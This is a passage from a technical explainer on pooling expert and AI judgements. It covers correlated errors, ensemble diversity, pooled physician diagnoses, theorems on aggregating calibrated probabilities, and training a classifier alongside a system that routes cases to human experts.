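| 3 | 89.6% | 86.2% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 88.1% |
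| 9 | 98.0% | 88.9% |
| Very many | approaches 100% | approaches 80% |

A very large group's vote is correct exactly when the guideline is correct, so thousands of experts do no better than one. Voting is most accurate with around ten experts.

Jury-theorem researchers call a shared influence of this kind an opinion leader. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) reviews research on opinion leaders, including a 1989 result that a single very influential source can cap a group's accuracy no matter how large the group is. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) expresses the opinion-leader model in terms of covariance and correlation, which makes it easier to apply results about one kind of model to the other.

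Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a more modest theorem, in which large groups are fallible but still better than small ones. The version in the encyclopedia allows misleading cases, which most voters get wrong, but requires helpful cases to balance them. For example, cases on which voters are right 48% of the time must be no more common than cases on which they are right 52% of the time. The guideline example breaks this rule, so its largest groups do worse than its medium-sized ones.

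A team can't predict its vote from pairwise correlations alone, as Braha and de Aguiar note in discussing work by Serguei Kaniovski. Suppose that three experts are each right 80% of the time and that the error correlation is zero for every pair. The team could still look like either of these:

| Number of experts who are right | Team 1 | Team 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 48% | 52% |
| Exactly two | 48% | 36% |
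| Exactly one | 0% | 12% |
| None | 4% | 0% |
| **Majority vote** | **96%** | **88%** |
| **Selection ceiling** | **96%** | **100%** |

Team 1 is better for voting, but a system that assigns each case to one expert can gain more from Team 2 if the strengths of that team's experts are predictable. The two teams have identical accuracy and pairwise correlation, which are the usual statistics.

Negatively correlated errors make a majority vote more accurate, but the gain can be small. The specialists' errors have a correlation of −0.125 because each specialist covers a different third of the cases, and the other two guess on that third. Three independent experts with the same 66.7% accuracy would score 74.1% by majority vote, so specialising this way adds less than one percentage point to the vote's accuracy, compared with 33 points under a perfect allocation system.

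Correlation matters in the same way when experts state probabilities. If two answers are equally likely beforehand and two experts with independent evidence each give the same answer an 80% chance, the team should raise its probability to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 94%. If the second expert is only repeating the first, the probability should stay at 80%. *Bayesian Classifier Fusion with an Explicit Model of Correlation* (Trick and Rothkopf, 2021) presents a statistical model for the cases in between. The more strongly the members' stated probabilities are correlated, the less certainty the team should gain by combining them.

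### Error and spread in numerical estimates

When experts estimate a quantity, such as a tumour's diameter, there is an exact relation between their disagreement and the benefit of averaging. Let m experts give estimates x₁, …, xₘ with average x̄, and let t be the true value. Each expert's error splits into two parts:

xᵢ − t = (xᵢ − x̄) + (x̄ − t).

Squaring this and averaging over the experts produces a cross term, 2(x̄ − t) times the average of (xᵢ − x̄). That average is zero because deviations from a mean always cancel. What remains can be rearranged as

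(x̄ − t)² = average of (xᵢ − t)² − average of (xᵢ − x̄)².

The squared error of the average estimate equals the average squared error of the individual estimates minus their spread. Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby introduced this identity to machine learning in 1994. Because the spread can't be negative, the average estimate's squared error is never larger than the experts' average squared error, though it can easily be larger than the best expert's.

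Looking for members who disagree more does not necessarily make a team more accurate. Although the spread is subtracted, changing an estimate to increase it usually changes the average squared error too. In the following invented example, the true value is 100.

| Estimates | Average squared error | Spread | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104, 106, 108 | 38.7 | 2.7 | 36.0 |
| 96, 106, 116 | 102.7 | 66.7 | 36.0 |
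| 88, 104, 106 | 65.3 | 64.9 | 0.4 |
| 104, 106, 122 | 178.7 | 64.9 | 113.8 |

The last three teams have almost the same spread, around 25 times that of the first. The extra spread makes no difference to one team's error, removes nearly all of another's, and triples the third's. Added disagreement helps when it pulls the average towards the truth, but one can't tell from the estimates alone whether it does.

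The identity describes a single case. Over many cases, if the experts have no bias, each has error variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the expected squared error of the average is

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m].

If the correlation between experts' errors (ρ) is 0.25, averaging nine experts' estimates reduces the mean squared error to a third of one expert's, but adding more experts can't reduce it below a quarter. If the experts all share a bias, its square is added to this error, and averaging doesn't reduce that part.

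### Does diversity help when the answers are labels?

Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, extended this kind of identity to many other measures of error. An ensemble is a group of models that answer together, and for these measures

expected loss = average bias + average variance − diversity.

Bias is the error of a model's typical prediction, and variance is how much its predictions change with chance differences in training, such as which examples it saw. Diversity is the members' average disagreement with the combined answer. The equation holds only if the method of combining answers matches the measure of error. The right method is the ordinary average for squared error, and for the logarithmic score commonly used for probabilities it is the geometric mean, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

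More diversity lowers the loss only if bias and variance stay the same. Wood and colleagues trained one ensemble of small neural networks and another of larger ones to recognise handwritten digits. The small networks were more diverse, but the ensemble of larger networks did better because its members were individually stronger.

They also studied how well diversity predicted an ensemble's gain in accuracy over its average member. When they changed only the number of networks or decision trees, diversity explained over 99% of the variation in the gain. When they changed the depth of the trees, which also changes how good each tree is, diversity explained about 59%. Replacing one expert with another resembles the second experiment, because the newcomer usually differs in ability as well as in outlook. Choosing the members of a human team by a diversity score is therefore risky.

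The equation does not hold for labels that are simply right or wrong. Wood and colleagues prove that no measure of disagreement can give the team's gain over its average member without using the correct labels, whatever rule combines the votes. For example, suppose three experts vote two to one. If the majority is right, the team makes no error and its members average a third of an error, so voting removes a third of an error. If the majority is wrong, the team makes one error and its members average two-thirds, so voting adds a third of an error. The disagreement is the same in both cases. Earlier researchers called it good diversity when the majority is right and bad diversity when the majority is wrong.

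The generalists split on 48% of cases. The majority is right on 38.4% of all cases and wrong on 9.6%, so voting gains (38.4 − 9.6)/3 = 9.6 points over the average member. The specialists split more often, on 75% of cases, but gain only 8.3 points from voting because the majority is right on 50% of all cases and wrong on 25%.

Diversity that makes a majority vote less accurate may still help when each case is routed to one expert. In a team of three, when the majority of a split vote is wrong, the third member is right but outvoted. These cases make up the whole gap between the majority vote and the selection ceiling. The gap is 25 points for the specialists, and an allocation system that recognises the kind of case can recover all of it. The generalists have a gap of 9.6 points, none of which can be recovered because their slips are random.

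### Pooled diagnoses by physicians

Medical researchers have tested pooling by combining doctors' independent diagnoses in simulated groups. Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, used 16,813 readings of 182 mammograms by 101 radiologists in the United States. On average, a radiologist recalled 76.2% of the women with cancer and 33.6% of those without it. Wolf and colleagues drew random groups of up to 15 radiologists and tried three rules for combining their readings. The first was a majority vote. The second recalled a woman if the share of votes for recall passed a threshold set on other mammograms, and the third did the same but gave more weight to the more accurate readers. All three rules beat the best radiologist in the group on average, and the gains levelled off at around nine readers.

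With a suitable threshold, groups of five radiologists caught 86.1% of cancers with about as many false alarms as a single reader. With a higher threshold, they caught about as many cancers as a single reader and cut false alarms from 33.6% to 22.6%. These improvements are large, but readers with independent errors would have achieved both at once. By Condorcet's arithmetic, a majority of five such readers with the same average rates would catch 90.9% of cancers and raise false alarms for 21.4% of healthy women. The actual groups fell short of this evidently because the radiologists found many of the same mammograms difficult.

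Weighting the votes by accuracy improved the results only slightly. Either the radiologists were fairly similar in skill, or about 90 mammograms were too few to measure the differences between them well.

*Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* (Kurvers, de Zoete and colleagues, 2018) examined when a group is more accurate than its best member. The researchers reanalysed two studies of lower-back images. In one, 13 chiropractors and radiologists each read the same 300 X-rays, of which 50 showed a serious abnormality. In the other, 14 readers each judged one of three sets of 100 magnetic resonance images. The researchers measured accuracy with Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. A perfect reader scores 1, and a reader who does no better than chance scores 0.

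For the X-rays, each of the 250 simulated groups at every size from three to nine scored higher than its average member. Kurvers and colleagues also compared the majority vote with the best reader in each possible group of three. They used 70% of the images to identify that reader and measure how much the members differed, and the other 30% to make the comparison. The vote tended to score higher than the best reader when the members' indices differed by less than about 0.17 on average, and lower when they differed by more. A gap of 0.17 is roughly the difference between a reader who catches 80% of abnormalities and one who catches 63% with the same rate of false alarms.

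This does not contradict the mammogram results, because Wolf and colleagues averaged over random groups without separating out the evenly matched ones. It also fits the odds rule, under which two much weaker colleagues should not overrule a strong one. The exact figure of 0.17 is less reliable. The simulated groups shared many of the same readers, and with only 70 magnetic resonance images to go on, the researchers must sometimes have picked the wrong reader as the best, which makes the vote look better. The broader pattern has more support. Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses* describes a study of breast and skin cancer, with more than 20,000 diagnoses by over 140 doctors, in which groups again beat their best member only when the members were similarly accurate. This held for both majority voting and following the most confident doctor.

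When there are many possible diagnoses, a vote in a small group often ends in a tie. Kämmer, Hautz and colleagues (2017), in *The Potential of Collective Intelligence in Emergency Medicine*, pooled medical students' diagnoses of simulated emergency patients. Following the most confident student worked best in groups of up to four, while choosing the most common diagnosis worked better in larger groups. Pooling five students' decisions raised accuracy by 22 percentage points.

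Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019) merged doctors' lists of possible diagnoses into one ranked list in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*. Accuracy rose from 62.5% for individual doctors to 75.1% for pairs and 85.6% for groups of nine, according to Harvard University's *Pooling doctors' diagnoses could improve accuracy*. Some of that gain may come from merged lists covering more possibilities, which a vote for a single answer would not do.

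Barnett and colleagues also found that groups of non-specialists beat individual specialists on cases in the specialists' own fields, so pooling did better than the simplest form of routing, which is sending a case to someone with the right job title. In *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting* (Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues, 2024), pooling family doctors' diagnoses with equal weights improved accuracy, whereas choosing the diagnosis by seniority reduced it. Choosing by confidence added little. The more confident doctors were more accurate on written cases, but not when actors played the patients.

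## Why are accuracy and confidence not enough to combine members well?

If every member of a team states how sure it is, the team can average the probabilities or follow the most confident member, without any record of how the members behave together. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024), a study of people and language models, names two key conditions for such a team to beat its members: higher confidence should go with higher accuracy, and the members should make different errors. But a team can meet both conditions and still do worse than every one of its members.

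### Two clinics with the same statistics

In an invented example, members A and B each state the probability that a patient is ill. They assess 120 patients at each of two clinics.

| A says | B says | Patients | Ill at Clinic 1 | Ill at Clinic 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 90 | 90 | 82 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 10 | 8 | 0 |

Both members are calibrated at both clinics. At Clinic 1, A gives 100 patients a 0.9 probability of being ill, and 90 of them are ill. A gives another 20 patients a probability of 0.4, and 8 of them are ill. Working alone, A would answer "ill" at 0.9 and "healthy" at 0.4, and would be right for 90 + 12 = 102 of the 120 patients, or 85%. The same figures hold for B at Clinic 1 and for both members at Clinic 2.

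Averaging does badly at Clinic 1, where the team is right about only 92 patients (76.7%). When the members disagree, their average is 0.65, so the team answers "ill", but all 20 of these patients are healthy. Following the more confident member produces the same answers, because 0.9 is further from 0.5 than 0.4 is. Someone who knew how often patients with each combination of answers had been ill would answer "ill" when the members agree and "healthy" when they don't, and would be right about 118 patients (98.3%). That is above the selection ceiling of 93.3%, because this rule overrules both members and answers "ill" when they both say 0.4.

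| Rule | Clinic 1 | Clinic 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Either member alone | 85% | 85% |
| Average, or follow the more confident member | 76.7% | 90% |
| "Ill" only if both say 0.9 | 93.3% | 80% |
| "Ill" whenever the two agree | 98.3% | 71.7% |

At Clinic 2, averaging is the best possible rule, and the rule that was nearly perfect at Clinic 1 is the worst of the four. Yet the two clinics have the same individual accuracies, stated probabilities, number of patients for each pair of answers, error correlation (0.35) and selection ceiling. They differ only in how many of the patients with each pair of answers are ill.

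Calibration describes one member's answers taken alone. Of the patients A rates at 0.9, 90% are ill, but that is an average over all of B's answers. At Clinic 1, none of the patients that A rates at 0.9 and B rates at 0.4 are ill.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Peng and colleagues proved that this problem affects nearly every fixed rule. In their setting, each of n members states a probability that a case is positive, and all the members are calibrated. A member working alone answers "yes" above 0.5 and "no" below it. A combination rule turns the list of probabilities (p₁, …, pₙ) into a yes or a no, and always gives the same answer to the same list. Two definitions complete the setting:

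- A rule is reliable if, on every possible set of cases with calibrated members, it is at least as accurate as the least accurate member.
- A rule is non-collaborative if it always gives one particular member's answer, as long as nobody states a probability of exactly 0 or 1. (If that member says exactly 0.5, the rule can give either answer but must stick to it.)

The theorem is that every reliable rule is non-collaborative. Reliability requires very little, far less than complementarity, but averaging, majority voting and following the most confident member are all unreliable.

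The proof constructs a trap for any rule that does not always follow the same member. For each member, such a rule must contradict that member on at least one list of probabilities. Averaging contradicts B, for example, when A says 0.9 and B says 0.4. The trap for this pair needs only 32 cases:

- On three negative cases, A says 0.9 and B says 0.4.
- On 27 positive cases, A sees no difference from those three and again says 0.9. B recognises them and says 1.
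- On two positive cases, B sees no difference from the first three and again says 0.4. A recognises them and says 1.

Both members are calibrated, since 27 of the 30 cases A rates at 0.9 are positive, as are two of the five B rates at 0.4. Averaging gets only the three negative cases wrong, and so does A. B answers "no" on all five of its uncertain cases and makes only two errors, so averaging does as well as A but worse than B.

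Swapping the roles of A and B gives another 32 cases, on which the rule is as accurate as B and less accurate than A. Over all 64 cases, averaging makes six errors and each member makes five, so the team's accuracy is 90.6% and each member's is 92.2%. The rule cannot adapt because its only inputs are the probabilities. A rule that gave "no" for both pairs would fail on a similar set of cases with the positives and negatives reversed. For a team of any size, Peng and colleagues build one such set for each member and then mix the sets.

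The theorem has an exception for certainty. When a calibrated member gives a probability of exactly 1, the case is always positive, whatever the other members say. A team can therefore let one member decide every case unless another member is certain of a different answer. High confidence is not enough, because a member who gives a probability of 0.95 can be wrong every time a colleague disagrees. In practice nobody can verify certainty, since a member who has been right on all of 300 "certain" answers might still be wrong about 1% of the time.

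The result is about the worst case, so it shows that a rule will fail somewhere but not how often it fails on real data. It also covers only rules without randomness. Choosing a member at random for each case is reliable, but it can never beat the best member.

This result is also specific to yes-or-no accuracy. At Clinic 1, averaging lowers accuracy from 85% to 76.7%, but it also lowers the mean squared error of the probabilities from 0.115 to 0.105. As with numerical estimates, an average can never have a higher squared error than the worst member. Peng and colleagues leave open what happens with other measures of error and with more than two classes.

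### Escaping the theorem through independence

A team can escape the theorem if it knows that its members' evidence is independent once the true answer is given. Each member's probability then contributes separate evidence, and Bayes' rule says how to combine it. Guo, Li and Mu (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts*, give the formula for n calibrated members with probabilities eᵢ, where q is the overall share of positive cases:

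P(positive) = (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹ ∏eᵢ / [(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹ ∏eᵢ + qⁿ⁻¹ ∏(1 − eᵢ)].

For two members, this means multiplying their odds and dividing by the overall odds of a positive case. The division is needed because each member's odds already reflect the overall share of positive cases, so multiplying them counts that share twice.

The formula gives wrong probabilities when its assumption is false. At both clinics, 98 of the 120 patients are ill, so the overall odds are 98 to 22. When A's estimate is 0.9 (odds of 9) and B's is 0.4 (odds of 2/3), the formula gives a 57% chance of illness. In fact, 0% of patients with these estimates are ill at Clinic 1, and 80% are ill at Clinic 2. At Clinic 1, the formula is 76.7% accurate, the same as averaging.

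A person and a model looking at the same image are unlikely to be independent in this sense. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies a method that assumes they are. If the model has already extracted all the information in an image, the person's answer adds no evidence, but the method still counts it as new evidence and becomes overconfident. In a test on photographs that people had labelled, the best-calibrated version of a classifier never produced the best combined predictions.

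Nalisnick and colleagues then combined a skin-lesion classifier with simulated experts. When the simulated expert saw only the patient's age, sex and lesion location, the best-calibrated classifier did give the best combination. This fits the theory, because the expert and the classifier had different information. Real doctors also see the lesion, so their answers would overlap more with the classifier's.

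A team that is predicting a number doesn't need full independence. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, consider a person who knows their own track record and can compare an AI system's predictions with their own, but doesn't know how accurate the AI is. The paper's main model assumes that both predictions have normally distributed errors. The person can remove the part of the AI's prediction that their own prediction already explains, then adjust their prediction by a cautious fraction of what is left. This is guaranteed to reduce their mean squared error if the AI's predictions rise with the true value by at least some known amount and its errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the person's.

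If the errors may be positively correlated, the guarantee requires

γ < δ × h,

where γ is the largest plausible covariance between the two sets of errors, δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's predictions and the truth, and h is the share of the variation in the person's predictions that is error. If h is 20%, the shared error has to be less than a fifth of δ. The condition therefore gets stricter as the person gets better.

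Byun and Wilder found positive correlations between the errors of people and OpenAI's GPT-5 models on both forecasting tasks they tried. The correlation was 0.96 for questions drawn from prediction markets and data series, where the cautious adjustment brought no gain. It was 0.22 for forecasts of the results of social-science experiments, where the adjustment reduced the squared error by about 3%. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, because an event that nobody could have foreseen makes everyone's forecasts wrong in the same direction. Asking the model for contrarian reasoning made the correlation negative on the social-science task and raised the gain to about 6%, even though the model's forecasts became less accurate. No other instruction made the correlation negative on either task.

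### Escaping it with data on joint behaviour

The more dependable way around the theorem is to record the outcomes of past cases for each combination of answers. The team can then adapt its rule to each setting instead of using one fixed rule for all of them, so the theorem does not apply. This record lets the team tell the two clinics apart easily. If the first five patients on whom A and B disagree all turn out to be healthy, the team is very unlikely to be in Clinic 2, where this would happen only 0.03% of the time. About 30 patients would usually be enough to find five disagreements.

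Real differences are smaller, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Two members who each choose among ten levels of confidence can produce 100 combinations, and four can produce 10,000. A team that can't fill such a table has to group similar cases or fit a statistical model. Researchers have also looked for cheaper ways to collect the labels.

A record of the answers without the outcomes is sometimes informative too. Guo, Li and Mu give an example with two calibrated weather forecasters. On the first third of the days, forecaster 1 puts the chance of rain at 1/3 and forecaster 2 puts it at 2/3. On the middle third both say 1/3, and on the last third forecaster 1 says 2/3 and forecaster 2 says 1/3. Because forecaster 1 is calibrated and says 2/3 only on the last third, it must rain on two-thirds of those days. The same reasoning applied to forecaster 2 shows that it must rain on two-thirds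 of the days in the first third. Forecaster 1 says 1/3 throughout the first and middle thirds, so it must rain on one-third of those days overall. The rain in the first third already makes up that total, so it never rains in the middle third. A team that works this out is right on 77.8% of days, compared with 66.7% for either forecaster alone.

Guo, Li and Mu prove that, with perfectly calibrated members, the best rule based on how often each combination of answers occurs is guaranteed to do at least as well as the best single member, but it may not be guaranteed to do better. A and B give each pair of answers as often at one clinic as at the other, so the team can't tell from these frequencies which clinic it is in. No rule based on them can guarantee more than 85% accuracy at both clinics, and the team can already achieve 85% by following A.

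Joint data are harder to use for routing if an expert relies on information that the allocation system lacks. Suppose an expert is right 95% of the time when they know the patient well and 55% of the time when they don't, the two situations are equally common, and a model is right 80% of the time in both. A system that can't distinguish the situations has only the expert's average accuracy of 75% to go on, so it sends every case to the model and scores 80%. If it could distinguish them, it would send the expert only the patients they know well and score 87.5%. Nalisnick and colleagues show that an allocation system can be optimal only if it can identify the cases on which the expert is more likely to be right than the model. Pooling is less affected by this problem because the expert's answer carries some of the hidden information.

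### Conditions for a gain

Campagner and colleagues, who sort cases by whether the person, the AI and the final decision are each right, also derived exact conditions for complementarity, which they call synergy. They write each outcome as three digits in that order, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong, so 101 means that only the AI was wrong. The conditions are:

- Human Correction: P(101) > P(010). When the final decision sides with the person against the AI, it is right more often than wrong.
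- Algorithmic Correction: P(011) > P(100). When it sides with the AI against the person, it is right more often than wrong.
- Agreement: P(001) = P(110) = 0. When the person and the AI agree, the final decision follows them.

If Agreement holds, the final decision is more accurate than both the person and the AI exactly when both kinds of correction hold. The proof is a matter of subtraction. The final decision's accuracy minus the AI's is

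P(001) + P(101) − P(010) − P(110),

and Agreement removes the first and last terms. Comparing the final decision with the person gives the Algorithmic Correction condition in the same way. Without Agreement, both of these must hold:

P(101) − P(010) > P(110) − P(001)

P(011) − P(100) > P(110) − P(001).

The right-hand side is the net loss from departing from shared answers. It is negative if those departures correct more errors than they introduce.

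These conditions explain the results at the two clinics. When A and B agree, averaging always gives their shared answer. When they disagree at Clinic 1, it gives A's answer for ten patients and B's for another ten, and is wrong about all twenty, so it gets ten fewer patients right than either member. At Clinic 2, it is right about eight patients in each group of ten, so it gets six more right than either member.

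The same accounting applies to real decisions in a study of 21 endoscopists. They diagnosed colorectal lesions from video clips, saw an AI tool's answer and then made a final decision.

| Doctor's first answer | AI's answer | Final decision right | Final decision wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 6,464 | 173 |
| Right | Wrong | 954 | 540 |
| Wrong | Right | 827 | 251 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 245 | 1,126 |

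The final decisions were right 80.2% of the time, compared with 76.9% for the doctors' first answers and 72.9% for the AI. The doctors were right in 954 of the 1,205 cases where they kept their own answer against the AI's, and in 827 of the 1,367 where they switched to the AI's answer. Both kinds of correction held, and the doctors also fixed more shared errors (245) than they introduced (173). Four of Campagner and colleagues' seven datasets showed no synergy. In those four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians and Human Correction failed.

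A team can follow the common advice to accept an AI's correct answers and reject its wrong ones more often than not, and still do worse than the person alone. Suppose that only the person is right on 35 cases and only the AI is right on 24. If the final decisions are right on 20 of the 35 and 14 of the 24, they follow the advice, but their total of 34 is one less than the person would have scored alone on these cases. A team can also beat both members without following the advice. In a study of videos of ulcerative colitis, when the doctors' first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, the doctors rejected the AI's answer about twice as often as they accepted it, but the final decisions were still more accurate overall than either the doctors or the AI alone.

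Like complementarity, these conditions can be checked only afterwards, but they show which numbers a pilot study should collect. The no-free-lunch theorem covers even rules that are given a calibrated probability from every member on every case. This makes it stronger than Campagner and colleagues' description, which limits it to rules that use only the members' overall accuracies.

### How correlation limits the gain

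Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, measured how similar people's and classifiers' judgements are, and calculated how much this similarity reduces the accuracy of their combined judgements. They distorted 1,200 photographs to four different degrees and asked 145 people to sort them into 16 categories, such as "bear" and "oven", and to rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image classifiers, all older neural networks, sorted the same pictures. The researchers used labelled examples to fit a statistical model that combines the judgements of any two members and estimates how strongly their underlying confidence scores are correlated.

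The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a classifier, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two classifiers. A person paired with a classifier could therefore do better than two people, even when the classifier was less accurate than a person. Steyvers and colleagues count this as complementarity only if the mixed pair beats both a pair of people and a pair of classifiers, which is a different test from beating the best single member. The mixed pair passed this test only when the person and the classifier were about equally accurate. Even with no correlation between them, too large a difference in accuracy would make the pair fail.

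Their formula also shows when a pair beats its stronger member. Let s be the stronger member's ability, measured by how far its score for the correct answer tends to stand above its scores for wrong ones. Let k be the weaker member's ability as a fraction of s, and let ρ be the correlation between their scores. If their scores are equally variable, the formula can be rearranged as

(ability of the pair)² = s² × [1 + (k − ρ)² / (1 − ρ²)].

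For equally able members, k is 1 and the bracket becomes 2 / (1 + ρ). This is greater than 1 for every correlation below 1, so the pair always gains something. With two possible answers and two members who are each right 75% of the time, the formula gives:

| Correlation between scores | Accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|
| 0 | 83.0% |
| 0.4 | 79.0% |
| 0.7 | 76.8% |
| 0.9 | 75.6% |

If the members are unequal, the gain disappears when ρ equals k, because the weaker member's score is then a noisier version of the stronger member's. For example, a member who is right 66% of the time adds nothing to one who is right 80% of the time if their scores have a correlation of 0.5. With no correlation, the pair would be right 82.7% of the time. If the correlation is higher than k, the weaker member becomes useful again, because its score helps reveal the error in the stronger member's score. A team can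 use this only if it has learned the correlation from data.

Confidence helped in this study because the combination model had learned how it related to accuracy. On the most distorted photographs, mixed pairs were right 63.6% of the time when the model used only their answers. Accuracy rose to 74.8% when the model also used both members' confidence and corrected for the categories each tended to confuse. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapts the same approach to people and language models, and also estimates the correlation from data.

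### Is there a single correlation threshold?

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, propose a simpler test. They argue that a person and an AI can beat the better of the two only if their error correlation is below a threshold ρ\*, and that above it no way of combining their answers and confidence can help. If a₊ and a₋ are the higher and lower accuracies, their formula is

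ρ\* ≈ (1 − a₊)(a₋ − a₊ + a₊a₋) / [(1 − a₊)(1 − a₋)].

For two members with the same accuracy a, the threshold reduces to a² / (1 − a). It is 0.5 when both members are guessing, 0.9 when both are right 60% of the time, 1 at an accuracy of about 62%, and 2.25 at 75%. No correlation can be greater than 1, so the formula sets no limit for equally accurate members above 62%.

Guo, Wu and Yiu say in a footnote that the formula is exact only near chance, and that for more accurate members the threshold also depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Near chance, the threshold is roughly a, but they use this approximation well outside that range. For example, they say that an error correlation of 0.80 probably rules out any gain for two radiologists who are each right 75% of the time. They also write that near-perfect members need a correlation close to zero, but in both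 the formula and the approximation, the threshold rises with accuracy.

The formula of Steyvers and colleagues gives a different result for the two radiologists. If their scores are normally distributed, an error correlation of 0.80 at this accuracy corresponds to a correlation of about 0.96 between the scores, and the pair would gain about a quarter of a percentage point. The claim that they cannot gain is therefore wrong, but the gain is too small to justify a second reading, so the practical advice still holds. A low correlation doesn't guarantee a gain either. The earlier pair of experts with independent noise gained nothing from each other because they gave only yes-or-no answers.

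Guo, Wu and Yiu tested their threshold on 4,000 human-classifier pairs from the photograph study. The 2,153 pairs below the threshold gained 4.2% on average, and the 1,847 pairs above it gained 0.3%, with a confidence interval from −0.2% to 0.8%. This is good evidence that pairs with less correlated errors gain more, but weak evidence for a cut-off, since a gain that shrinks gradually as correlation rises would also produce a large average below the threshold and a small one above it.

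## How is a model trained to cover what several experts get wrong?

A model helps a team most on the cases its experts get wrong, but ordinary training maximizes the model's accuracy over all cases. Hemmer and colleagues designed a training method that focuses the model on the experts' errors, and later researchers fixed several of the method's weaknesses.

### The classifier and the allocation system

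Hemmer and colleagues train two neural networks at the same time, a classifier and an allocation system. Both take a case's features, such as a numerical summary of an X-ray. The classifier gives each class a probability, and the allocation system gives each team member, including the classifier, a score. The experts' recorded answers enter the calculation as fixed numbers, 1 for the class an expert chose and 0 for every other class. The method therefore needs every expert's answer to every training case, as well as the reference label.

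For each training case, the calculation has four steps:

1. The softmax function turns the allocation scores a₁, …, aₘ₊₁ into positive weights that add up to 1: wⱼ = exp(aⱼ) / Σ exp(aₗ).
2. The same function turns the classifier's scores into class probabilities cᵢ.
3. The team's probability for class i is a weighted sum of the members' answers, P(i) = w₁h₁ᵢ + … + wₘhₘᵢ + wₘ₊₁cᵢ, where hⱼᵢ is 1 if expert j chose class i and 0 otherwise.
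4. The loss is the cross-entropy, −log P(y), where y is the reference label. It is zero when the team gives the true class a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

The training program then adjusts both networks slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over many batches of cases.

At run time, the allocation system scores the members for a new case, and the member with the highest score answers alone. Training uses the weighted sum as a smooth substitute for this rule, because a small change in the scores usually leaves the chosen member the same and occasionally switches it, so the program has no slope to follow. Hemmer and colleagues adapted the weighted sum from the "mixture of experts", a 1991 design in which several networks learn to divide the cases among themselves. They replaced all but one of the networks with people.

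### One training step

Suppose the weights on a case are 0.4 for expert 1, 0.4 for expert 2 and 0.2 for the classifier. Expert 1 is right, expert 2 is wrong, and the classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.3. The team's probability for the true class is

0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.46.

Expert 1 contributes 0.40 of this total, or 87%, and the classifier contributes 0.06, or 13%. Differentiating the loss shows how strongly training pushes each member's allocation score up or down. The push equals the member's share of the total minus its current weight.

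| Member | Weight | Share of the total | Push on the score | Weight after a full step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.400 | 0.87 | +0.47 | 0.585 |
| Expert 2 | 0.400 | 0 | −0.40 | 0.245 |
| Classifier | 0.200 | 0.13 | −0.07 | 0.170 |

The last column adds the whole push to each score, whereas real training takes much smaller steps. The classifier loses a little weight because it gave the true class 0.3, which is less than the team's 0.46.

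Training also changes the classifier itself. If c is the probability it gives the true class and w is its weight, the push on its score for that class is

w × c × (1 − c) / P = 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.46 = 0.09.

If expert 1 is also wrong, the team's probability falls to 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, and the push on the classifier becomes 0.042 / 0.06 = 0.70, about 7.7 times as strong as before. Because the classifier now supplies all of the team's probability, a full step would also raise its weight from 0.20 to 0.45.

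If the classifier were trained alone, the push would be 1 − c = 0.70 in both situations. Hemmer and colleagues' loss multiplies that push by the classifier's share of the team's probability, which is 13% when expert 1 is right and 100% when both experts are wrong. The classifier therefore learns as much as it would alone from cases that every expert misses, and much less from cases that at least one expert gets right. As the experts gain weight on the kinds of case they handle well, the classifier's share on those cases shrinks further, which reinforces the division of labour.

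This training produces a specialist only if the experts fail on recognisable kinds of case. If their errors are random, the cases that most strongly influence the classifier during training look like all the others, so it has nothing to specialise in.

Hemmer and colleagues show the resulting division of labour for one team of two radiologists, whom they identify by number. Each column of the table covers the X-rays that the allocation system sent to one team member.

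| Accuracy of | Sent to the classifier | Sent to radiologist 357 | Sent to radiologist 117 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 97.7% | 78.9% | 96.4% |
| Radiologist 357 | 31.9% | 98.8% | 98.6% |
| Radiologist 117 | 61.7% | 79.9% | 94.7% |

The classifier did very well on the X-rays routed to it, which both radiologists found hard. Radiologist 357 did worse than chance on them, so those errors probably follow a visible pattern. The classifier was much less accurate on the X-rays routed to radiologist 357. The last column shows a fault in the routing, because radiologist 117 was the least accurate of the three on the cases routed to them. Hemmer and colleagues point out that each member was more accurate on the cases they received than on the other cases, but good routing requires sending each case to the member who is most accurate on it.

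### Weighting a committee instead

The joint framework of Keswani and colleagues also trains a classifier and an allocation system together, but it gives each member a separate weight between 0 and 1, and the weights need not add up to 1. With two classes, let s be the total weight of the experts who answer "positive", plus the classifier's weight times its probability for "positive". The team's probability for "positive" is

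σ(s) = exp(s) / (exp(s) + exp(1 − s)),

and the team answers "positive" when s is above 0.5. The total loss is α₁ times the classifier's own loss plus α₂ times the team's cross-entropy.

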